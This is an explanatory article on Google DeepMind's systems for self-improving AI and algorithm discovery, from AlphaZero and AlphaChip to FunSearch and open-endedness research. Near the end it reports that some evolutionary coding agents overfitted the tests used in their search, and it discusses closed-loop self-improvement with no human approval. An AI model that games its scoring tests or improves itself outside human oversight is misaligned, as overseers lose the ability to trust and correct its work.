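# Google DeepMind on self-improving AI and AI-accelerated science

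## What self-improving AI means, and where Google DeepMind started

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, develops the Gemini models, which run Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Scientists know it best for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures and earned co-founder Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Since 2020 the laboratory has also built systems that lay out computer chips, find algorithms, prove theorems and suggest hypotheses to scientists. Some of this work can improve AI itself, because a faster algorithm or a better chip makes the next model cheaper to train, and that model may then find better algorithms and chips.

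In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Google DeepMind's claims about RSI grew quickly. In May 2025 the laboratory reported that AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based system that writes and tests programs, had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By November 2026 its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' capabilities, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The significance of both claims depends on what "self-improvement" means, and people use the term for very different things.

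### What the phrase covers

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this would include almost every technology in human history. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a much stricter definition in *When AI builds itself*, where the term means a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Google DeepMind's researchers use a definition between these two. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define RSI as AI facilitating its own research and development, and they think that weak loops that still involve people are "arguably already at play".

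Much of the current work on self-improving AI helps human engineers. A coding assistant writes or corrects a program, so the engineer gets more done and the next model arrives sooner. In a May 2026 interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis used the term "soft self-improvement" to describe coding agents that make engineers "much more productive".

An AI system can also improve one component of its own training stack, meaning the chips, low-level code, schedulers and algorithms a laboratory uses to train a model. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is an example. People picked the component and decided whether to adopt the result. The benefit is fairly easy to measure because engineers can time the old version against the new one.

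In closed-loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI conceives, builds and tests its successor without people choosing, checking or approving the steps. Most predictions of sudden, runaway progress are about this case.

The differences appear in the stages of building a model, which overlap and repeat. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new mixture of training data would help. They write code to test it, run experiments on small models and judge whether the results justify a change. The laboratory then trains the full-size model, and somebody approves its release. Release here includes internal use, because a model that writes the laboratory's code affects its successor before any customer uses it.

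| Stage | Help for engineers | One component improved | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People | People | AI |
| Writing code | AI, under direction | AI | AI |
| Running experiments | People and AI | AI | AI |
| Judging results | People | A scoring program, then people | AI |
| Training the model | People | People | AI |
| Approving release | People | People | AI |

Progress down this table is uneven. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but also found large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* described an industry in which people still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how close a laboratory is to a closed loop.

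### How gains feed back

A small piece of algebra helps to separate a useful saving from a runaway process. Suppose that an AI system improves AI development by some gain g. The improved process produces a better system, which makes a further gain of rg possible, then r²g, and so on. The number r is the feedback strength, the size of the next improvement divided by the size of the one that made it possible. If r is constant, at least 0 and below 1, the gains add up to a finite total:

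g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r)

If r is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total has no bound. With a first gain of 1%, the outcomes are these:

| r | Successive gains | Total after ten gains | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1%, then nothing | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, … | just under 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1%, 1%, 1%, … | 10% | no bound |

(Percentage gains multiply rather than add, but with gains this small the middle row would come to 2.01%.) A report of a 1% saving gives g but not r. To estimate r, a laboratory would also have to measure the next gain and show that the earlier one had caused it. The value of r can also change. It falls if each improvement is harder to find than the last. It could also rise towards 1, as it does when the gains are 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on. The ratio between successive gains is always below 1, but their sum grows without limit. The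 total is sure to stay bounded only if r stays below some fixed value under 1.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the problem with the first man-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a uranium pile six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. After a final pull of twelve inches, k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from the analogy, and uranium is better understood than AI research, but the example shows how small the difference can be between a process that settles and one that keeps growing.

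Economists have since tried to estimate where AI stands. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1%. They add the direct effect of today's algorithms on the discovery of new ones to the indirect effect through more capable AI. If the sum is above 1, progress accelerates by itself; at exactly 1, it continues at a steady exponential rate; below 1, growth slows. A sum below 1 is milder than an r below 1 in the simple model, because human researchers keep working and progress need not stop.

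A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and the researchers stress the uncertainty, but they also find signs that the gain per point has been rising.

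In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a ratio to judge whether AI self-improvement amplifies itself, which happens when the ratio is above 1. The ratio multiplies the research gain from a better AI system by the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. It doesn't depend on the pace of research, so a laboratory with many chips and good staff can advance fast while the ratio is below 1, and the ratio can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. Self-improvement can in principle amplify itself even with people in the process, provided they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. Burtsev also shows that improvements passing between laboratories can push a whole field over the threshold while each laboratory stays under it.

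### Why a score matters

Gemini is a large language model, a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Learning to predict text also enables a model to write computer code, and it can generate thousands of proposals, many of them wrong. Reinforcement learning is a different method that trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts and receives a number as its reward, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

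Both cases require a way to separate good attempts from bad ones. An evaluator is a program that scores proposed solutions automatically, so a search can run without human judges. For a sorting algorithm, it might check that the output is in order and count the steps. Fast scoring can make a system useful even if nearly all its proposals are wrong. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, a search finds one about every 17 minutes when each check takes a second, but about every two working years when each check takes an expert half a day.

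The score must also be reliable, because a search keeps whatever scores highest, even a candidate that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. In their account, nobody knows how to score general intelligence quickly and reliably, especially above human level, and without such scores self-improvement may stall or degenerate.

Progress can be very fast on tasks that have a good score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff set the goal and the checks in advance, so the test covers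 writing code and running experiments but not choosing a question.

### The laboratory and its plan

Hassabis, who had played chess seriously and worked in the video game industry, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it four years later for a reported £400m, according to The Next Web. DeepMind's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis recalled many people in 2010 had thought of as far-fetched science fiction, in a 2023 note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023). He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity. Genewein and colleagues use a lower bar, roughly the median person's performance across a very broad set of cognitive tasks, so two people at the laboratory can give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about the technology.

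On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team of Google Research. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind its competitors. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind, whose first big project was a series of models that became Gemini. From then on, one organisation built both the systems that discover algorithms and the large models that could benefit from those algorithms.

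The plan changed little. In May 2026, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford, "Step one: solve intelligence. Step two: use it to solve everything else," according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). AI research is one of the problems step two might solve, and progress on it would in turn help with step one.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind began with games. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that an early reinforcement-learning system went months without winning a game of Pong. AlphaZero became the model for later thinking about self-improvement. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started from random play and the rules, whereas earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that grandmasters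 and programmers had put in by hand.

For any position, its neural network produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. Before each move a search explores possible continuations, guided by p and v, and the moves it visits most often receive the highest probabilities in a revised set, π. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, where the rules supply the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

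(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error in the predicted result. The term with π falls as the network's probabilities come closer to those of the search, and the last term, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small. The adjusted network plays the next games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated games. The fully trained version then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, another champion program, and lost eight. The same design worked for chess, shogi and Go, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls surprising because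 the games are so different.

The rules made this possible. They determine which moves are legal, so the computer can generate as many valid games as its chips allow, and they determine who won, without error and with almost no computation. AlphaZero had a perfect evaluator for the whole task, and its opponent was always of a suitable strength because it played against a copy of itself. Few research problems offer anything similar. "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game," Hassabis said in an interview at Davos for Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

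The comparison has other limits. AlphaZero improved its play but not its learning algorithm or network design, which its engineers had fixed. Genewein and colleagues cite it both as an example of a system that bootstraps itself to superhuman skill and as a warning, because such repeated improvement often reaches a plateau. People at the laboratory still keep coming back to AlphaZero. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Google DeepMind's Schillings proposed that coding models could practise as AlphaZero did, by setting themselves problems and judging their own answers. He presented this as an opportunity and reported no measured result to match AlphaZero's. A program's speed is easy to score, but the quality of its architecture is much harder to score, and Schillings claimed only that models can judge it to some extent.

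In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than every person at all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good assumed that r stays at 1 or more. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not, because ideas can become harder to find and the loop can run short of other inputs.

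## 2020 to 2023: AI that lays out chips and finds algorithms

AlphaZero worked because the rules of chess and Go provide a perfect way to score games. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Google and DeepMind looked for practical problems they could score in a similar way. AlphaChip lays out computer chips, AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev writes short routines for sorting numbers. All three use reinforcement learning and treat the problem as a game. FunSearch, which followed at the end of 2023, uses a language model to write programs instead.

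Two of these problems bear directly on AI, because Google trains its models on its own chips, and those chips spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Other researchers have since beaten most of the records, sometimes with much simpler methods.

### AlphaChip

AlphaChip came from Google Brain, three years before Brain merged with DeepMind. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) announced the method in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) published it in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. Google named it AlphaChip in 2024.

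A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a control unit. Engineers must place the components of each block, including up to a few hundred large ones, called macros, and as many as millions of tiny logic gates, called standard cells. Short wires save power and time, but components that sit too close together leave no room for the wiring. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, engineers needed months to produce a good layout, and the software they used took up to 72 hours to evaluate each attempt.

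AlphaChip treats the block as a board. Its neural network places the macros on a grid, one at a time, and a conventional method then fills in clusters of standard cells. The network receives no reward until the end, when the finished layout earns

R = −wirelength − λ·congestion − γ·density

Congestion is the crowding of wires, density is the crowding of components, and the weights λ and γ are both 0.01. A computer can estimate wire length, congestion and density quickly, without running the full design software. There are about 1,000! ways to place 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells, a number with more than 2,500 digits, while Go has about 10³⁶⁰ positions. The researchers pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 other blocks, then trained it on each new block for up to six hours.

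Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts with human ones on five blocks of a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. The slowest signal had a shorter delay in AlphaChip's layout on all five. On the first block, that signal missed its deadline by 84 picoseconds in AlphaChip's layout, compared with 136 in the human one. But the total of all such delays was worse on three blocks, and AlphaChip's layouts used more power on two. The researchers described AlphaChip's layouts as "superior or comparable" to human work and predicted that AI-designed hardware would speed up AI, "creating a symbiotic relationship between the two fields".

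Google put 10 of the layouts into one TPU design in August 2020, 15 into the next in 2021 and 25 into a third, Trillium, in 2022, according to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They recalled that winning the TPU engineers' trust took a long time. The counts show that Google adopted the method, but they don't measure how much training time the layouts saved.

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing tools. In 2022 a team inside Google argued that simulated annealing, a decades-old method, outperformed it. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes for the worse, but less often as the search goes on. According to the Wikipedia article *AlphaChip (controversy)*, Google declined to publish the team's paper and dismissed one of the team's leaders, Satrajit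 Chatterjee, who sued. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its claims.

In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego reached a similar conclusion using public chip designs. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined the two studies and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

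Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run their method properly. They said the group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. According to their reply, the group had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512 and eight graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16, stopped training too early, and tested designs for older manufacturing processes. Goldie and colleagues described a blind test from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, and the rest were ties. They said Google could not publish a fuller comparison because the software licences forbid it.

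*Nature*'s investigation ran from September 2023 to April 2024 and found in the inventors' favour, according to Goldie and colleagues. In September 2024 the journal published an addendum to the paper and removed the editors' warning. Google also released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip, but without the comparison with commercial tools that critics had wanted. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told *Communications of the ACM* that he wasn't sure the product was new, though the name was.

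Few people in the argument were neutral. Goldie and Mirhoseini had invented the method. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written one of the two studies he combined. Andrew Kahng, a leader of the San Diego group, was the senior author of an earlier placement program that AlphaChip was claimed to beat.

The San Diego group repeated its tests with Google's objections in mind. In the version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that passed peer review in 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used Google's own pre-trained model, gave it twice the recommended training and added designs for 7-nanometre chips. Their results for one of these, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, were:

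| Layout by | Total wire (metres) | Total signal delay (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.88 | 1,449 | about 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 425 | about 780 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 6.10 | 240 | about 5 |
| Human experts | 6.52 | 357 | none given |

(Lower is better throughout, and one GPU counts as ten ordinary processors.)

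AlphaChip did better in the group's other tests, which covered three designs in three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in six. Pre-training also had mixed results. On a small processor design, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as the pre-trained ones. On the largest design, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, but training succeeded when it started from a pre-trained network.

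Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's reward score was a poor guide to the final quality of its good layouts. They ranked 30 good layouts of one design by reward and by final quality, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for timing.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published case in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results. The public evidence does not support the claim that AlphaChip is better than the best conventional tools. Google's layouts may still be good, but the company tests AlphaChip on TPU blocks whose designs are secret, so outsiders can't run rival programs on them.

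### AlphaTensor

DeepMind presented AlphaTensor in *Nature* in 2022. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven but requires more additions. The method also works on large matrices, because a large matrix can be cut into four blocks that take the place of the numbers. Multiplying large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so saving one multiplication outweighs the extra additions.

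Two of Strassen's seven products are

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer, because the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. All fast methods rely on products with unwanted terms that cancel when the products are combined.

To search for such methods, mathematicians describe matrix multiplication as a tensor T, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The entries of A, B and the answer are each numbered in order. The value at position (p, q, r) in T is 1 if the p-th entry of A times the q-th entry of B is one of the terms added to get the r-th entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, T is a 4×4×4 grid with eight ones in it.

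Each multiplication in a method corresponds to three lists of numbers. The list u gives the combination of entries from A, v gives the combination from B, and w shows which entries of the answer use the product. For m₃, they are u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). Together they define a grid u⊗v⊗w, in which the number at (p, q, r) is u_p·v_q·w_r. A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when its R grids add up to T:

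T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Mathematicians call this a decomposition of the tensor. A faster method is simply a decomposition with fewer terms.

AlphaTensor plays this as a game. The board starts as T. On each move the player chooses u, v and w and subtracts u⊗v⊗w from the board, and the game ends when every number on the board is zero. The player loses a point for each move, so the best game is the shortest. The list of moves is the new method, which a computer can check exactly. Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor combines a neural network with a search, but it has many more moves to consider. For 4×4 matrices, u, v and w contain 48 numbers in total. Even if each is only 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁸ possible moves, about 280 trillion.

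Strassen's method can also multiply 4×4 matrices, using 49 multiplications. It splits each matrix into four 2×2 blocks, multiplies the blocks with seven products, and computes each product with seven multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47. If a 4×4 method needs R multiplications, applying it recursively to matrices with n = 4ᵏ rows takes Rᵏ multiplications, which equals n to the power log₄R. A lower R reduces this exponent, so the saving increases as the matrices grow.

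| 4×4 method | Multiplications | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024×1,024 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | about 2.807 | 282 million |
| AlphaTensor, modulo 2 only | 47 | about 2.777 | 229 million |

The saving over Strassen at this size would be about 19%. But the method with 47 multiplications works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Two copies of an unwanted term cancel there but not in ordinary arithmetic. Neural networks don't use arithmetic modulo 2, so the 4×4 record was of no use for training them. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its later system, acknowledged that limit and claimed a 48-multiplication method for complex numbers.

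The mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 in 2022, the same year it was set. The title of their paper calls AlphaTensor's method "the FBHHRBNRSSSHK-algorithm" and describes it as "still not the end of the story". The name is made from the surname initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.

Their method, which Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) set out in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, starts from a correct decomposition, such as the usual method, and makes random changes that keep it correct. If two terms share a factor, for example, it can use the identity

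a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c)

This "flip" keeps the number of terms the same, but after many flips two terms may share two factors. They then merge into one, since a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗(c + c′), which saves a multiplication. Flips take little compute, and the method has no neural network to train.

Researchers have kept improving this approach. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) reports that one change to the set of moves produced a better 5×5 result, and that restricting the search to symmetrical methods led to new records for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices. AlphaTensor showed that reinforcement learning could find new algorithms in a well-studied field, but a random walk from a known answer found a better method for 5×5 matrices.

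### AlphaDev

Google DeepMind took the same approach to sorting in 2023. Software libraries usually sort a long list by splitting it into pieces, and they use special routines for the shortest pieces. These routines run so often that even a tiny speedup is worthwhile.

AlphaDev writes sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out, adding one instruction at a time. Its score rewards programs that sort their test inputs correctly and run quickly. A routine for three numbers is easy to check because three different numbers can arrive in only six orders, and a computer can try them all.

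AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Part of the task is finding the smallest of A, B and C. If an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, the smallest must be A or B, so the program can leave C out. AlphaDev found a place where this removes an instruction. The maintainers of libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library, adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines.

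It is less clear how much of this was new. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) had already generated fast routines for short lists in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*. They found that counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage. The speed came from modern processors running several instructions at once, and from instructions that move data conditionally without branching.

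Instruction counts can mislead for the same reason. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) timed AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers against a plain C++ version. The C++ version compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, yet AlphaDev's took about 6% longer after he subtracted the test's overhead. Neri thought somebody had very likely written his version before. Results like this depend on the processor, and he invited readers to repeat the test on their own machines.

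AlphaDev's routines can still be useful. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) put them inside merge sort, a standard method that sorts small pieces and then combines them. Routines for six, seven and eight items made merge sort substantially faster on lists of 10,000 to a million items, but most of the routines that accept lists of varying length made little difference. The comparison was with ordinary merge sort, so it shows that good short routines help but not that AlphaDev's are better than the alternatives.

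### FunSearch

FunSearch appeared online in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be pictured with the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that, on every feature, either all match or all differ. At most 20 cards can be laid out without such a trio. Mathematicians want to know the equivalent maximum for any number of features, n, which is the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three values in each of n dimensions so that no three lie on a line.

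For n = 8 the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. Taking every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 gives an easy solution with 256 points. The largest known set before FunSearch had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

It did not search for the points directly. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), a later study that reimplemented FunSearch, describes a division into three functions. People write two of them. One builds a set by going through the points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the other measures the size of the result. The language model writes only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number. The search then repeats four steps:

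1. The system takes some of the best priority functions so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new one.
3. The evaluator runs it and measures the set that it produces.
4. If the function works, the system adds it to the database with its score.

FunSearch is an evolutionary search in which the database of programs is the population and the language model supplies the mutations. The search improves the programs without training the language model, whereas AlphaTensor trained its own network on the problem.

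Programs can also be easier to interpret than lists of points. A set of 512 points in eight dimensions is a table of 4,096 numbers, where patterns are hard to see, while a priority function may be short enough to read. One of the researchers recalled in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that a FunSearch program gave the team a new insight into the problem. The insight let them restrict the search to a much smaller space, a crucial step that they could take only because the program was readable. There they quickly found bigger building blocks for large cap sets, which led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions.

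FunSearch is also easier to adapt to new problems than AlphaTensor. AlphaTensor plays a game in which the board is a tensor and the moves are lists of coefficients, so using it on another kind of problem would require a new game and a newly trained network. A FunSearch user needs a starting program and a way to score the results. *Automated Heuristic Design for Unit Commitment Using Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same loop to deciding which power-generating units to run, with total operating cost as the score. A model trained on a lot of code can propose programs for this without any special training. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* applied the method to two more mathematical problems, one of which asks for large sets of points with no isosceles triangles.

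FunSearch evolves only a single function, whereas its successor AlphaEvolve can change whole programs. Repeating FunSearch's famous result is also a weak test of newer language models, because the record-breaking program may be in their training data.

A high score may not mean that a search has found a new idea, either. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four later systems that follow the same approach. The most common kind of edit adjusted a constant in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The researchers also scored the programs for programming contest problems on tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems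 had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, so part of their apparent progress came from fitting the tests used in the search.

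## 2023 to 2026: Open-endedness as a route to superhuman intelligence

For each system in the last section, people chose the problem and decided how to score solutions. AlphaTensor could keep searching for faster ways to multiply matrices, but it could not have switched to another problem, such as sorting, on its own. Some researchers at Google DeepMind think AI has to overcome this limit before it can surpass human intelligence in general. They want open-ended systems, which keep producing artefacts that an observer finds both new and learnable. An artefact can be almost anything a system makes, such as an aircraft design, a proof or a strategy for Go.

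Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argued for this view in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author, led Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness Team, according to TWIML AI's profile of him. He had also worked on Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that rewrites its own instructions.

### The definition

In the definition that Hughes and colleagues propose, an observer watches a system produce artefacts one after another. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error in that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

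Novelty: for all t and T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

(E means the average over any randomness in the artefacts.) The novelty condition means that an observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising later. The learnability condition means that seeing more of the past always makes a given future artefact easier to predict.

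Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. Suppose the student's error in predicting a paper equals how many papers ahead it is, so ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After 10 papers, the error is 5 for the 15th paper and 10 for the 20th, so the work gets more surprising. After 15 papers, the error for the 20th has fallen to 5, so the student is also learning, and the laboratory is open-ended for this student.

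The observer has to choose how to measure the prediction error before seeing any artefacts, and this choice determines what counts as interesting. For example, a student who doesn't care about fonts leaves them out of the prediction.

The conditions require surprises to keep growing, but not by any minimum amount. If the errors for successive future papers were 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, they would rise for ever without reaching 1. A system could therefore be open-ended in this sense while its progress slowed almost to nothing.

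### What passes the test

A television showing pure static fails the novelty requirement because the observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching to channels with new, arbitrary patterns of noise, each switch can surprise the observer, but the television fails the learnability requirement because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

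AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, meets the definition of open-endedness. Its artefacts are the successive strategies it produces during training. It wins with moves that professionals think unlikely. People who study its games do better against it, but it keeps finding strategies that beat them. However, it can only surprise people at Go. Hughes and colleagues say that this kind of self-play can't by itself produce discoveries that combine ideas from different fields.

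Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Somebody who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero's play, and an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from it. Critics can fairly object that this makes open-endedness a property of the audience as much as of the system. Hughes and colleagues reply that researchers can measure it once they settle on an observer, for example by testing how well people predict a system's output. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. No computer can carry out that method exactly, so in practice researchers would choose particular people as observers, and an expert and a beginner may disagree.

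A system can also pass the test without having explored its subject thoroughly. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Some systems are open-ended only for a while. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible variations. Its training favoured the tasks it could learn most from, and it kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

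A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, for the same reason that static is not. An observer who could model the whole dataset would eventually have nothing left to learn from the model's output. People may not notice this because no reader can remember that much text.

Hughes and colleagues admit two gaps in this reasoning. Laboratories retrain their models on new data, including the models' own conversations, so the dataset isn't really fixed. A model can also combine ideas in new ways when something outside it checks the results, as FunSearch's evaluator did.

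### The argument for superhuman AI

The case that superhuman AI needs open-endedness has four steps:

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies keep inventing things and adding to their knowledge, so an ASI must be able to do this too.
3. Training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce that ability.
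4. Foundation models, which are large models such as Gemini with very broad training data, can supply what earlier open-ended systems lacked.

The definition of ASI already contains much of the conclusion. If discovery is one of the tasks, an ASI has to be able to make discoveries. But a machine that beat every person at every existing job, without inventing anything, would still transform the economy, and many people would call it superhuman. Even if every ASI must be open-ended, an open-ended system need not become an ASI, as AlphaGo shows.

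The third step rests partly on the possibility that laboratories will soon run out of high-quality text and images. Hughes and colleagues also point out that people rarely record how ideas develop, so a dataset of finished work contains few examples of the process. To keep surprising an observer, a system must continually adjust to what that observer has already seen. They therefore doubt that anyone could efficiently collect suitable data in advance, though they don't claim it is impossible.

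They also predicted in 2024 that gains from scaling up on passive data alone would soon plateau. The prediction is hard to check because laboratories have not relied on passive data alone. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted in 2025 that reinforcement learning is behind the newer "reasoning" models.

The fourth step addresses an old problem in the field. Novelty is easy to generate, since a random program is almost certainly new, but nearly all of it is worthless. Foundation models pick up a sense of what people find interesting from the vast amounts of human writing and pictures they are trained on. They can also make sensible variations on an existing example, so one model can both propose candidates and help choose between them.

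Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is an early example. A language model sets the agent's next task and writes code to carry it out. The agent saves the skills that work so that it can combine them later. It improves without any change to the model's weights.

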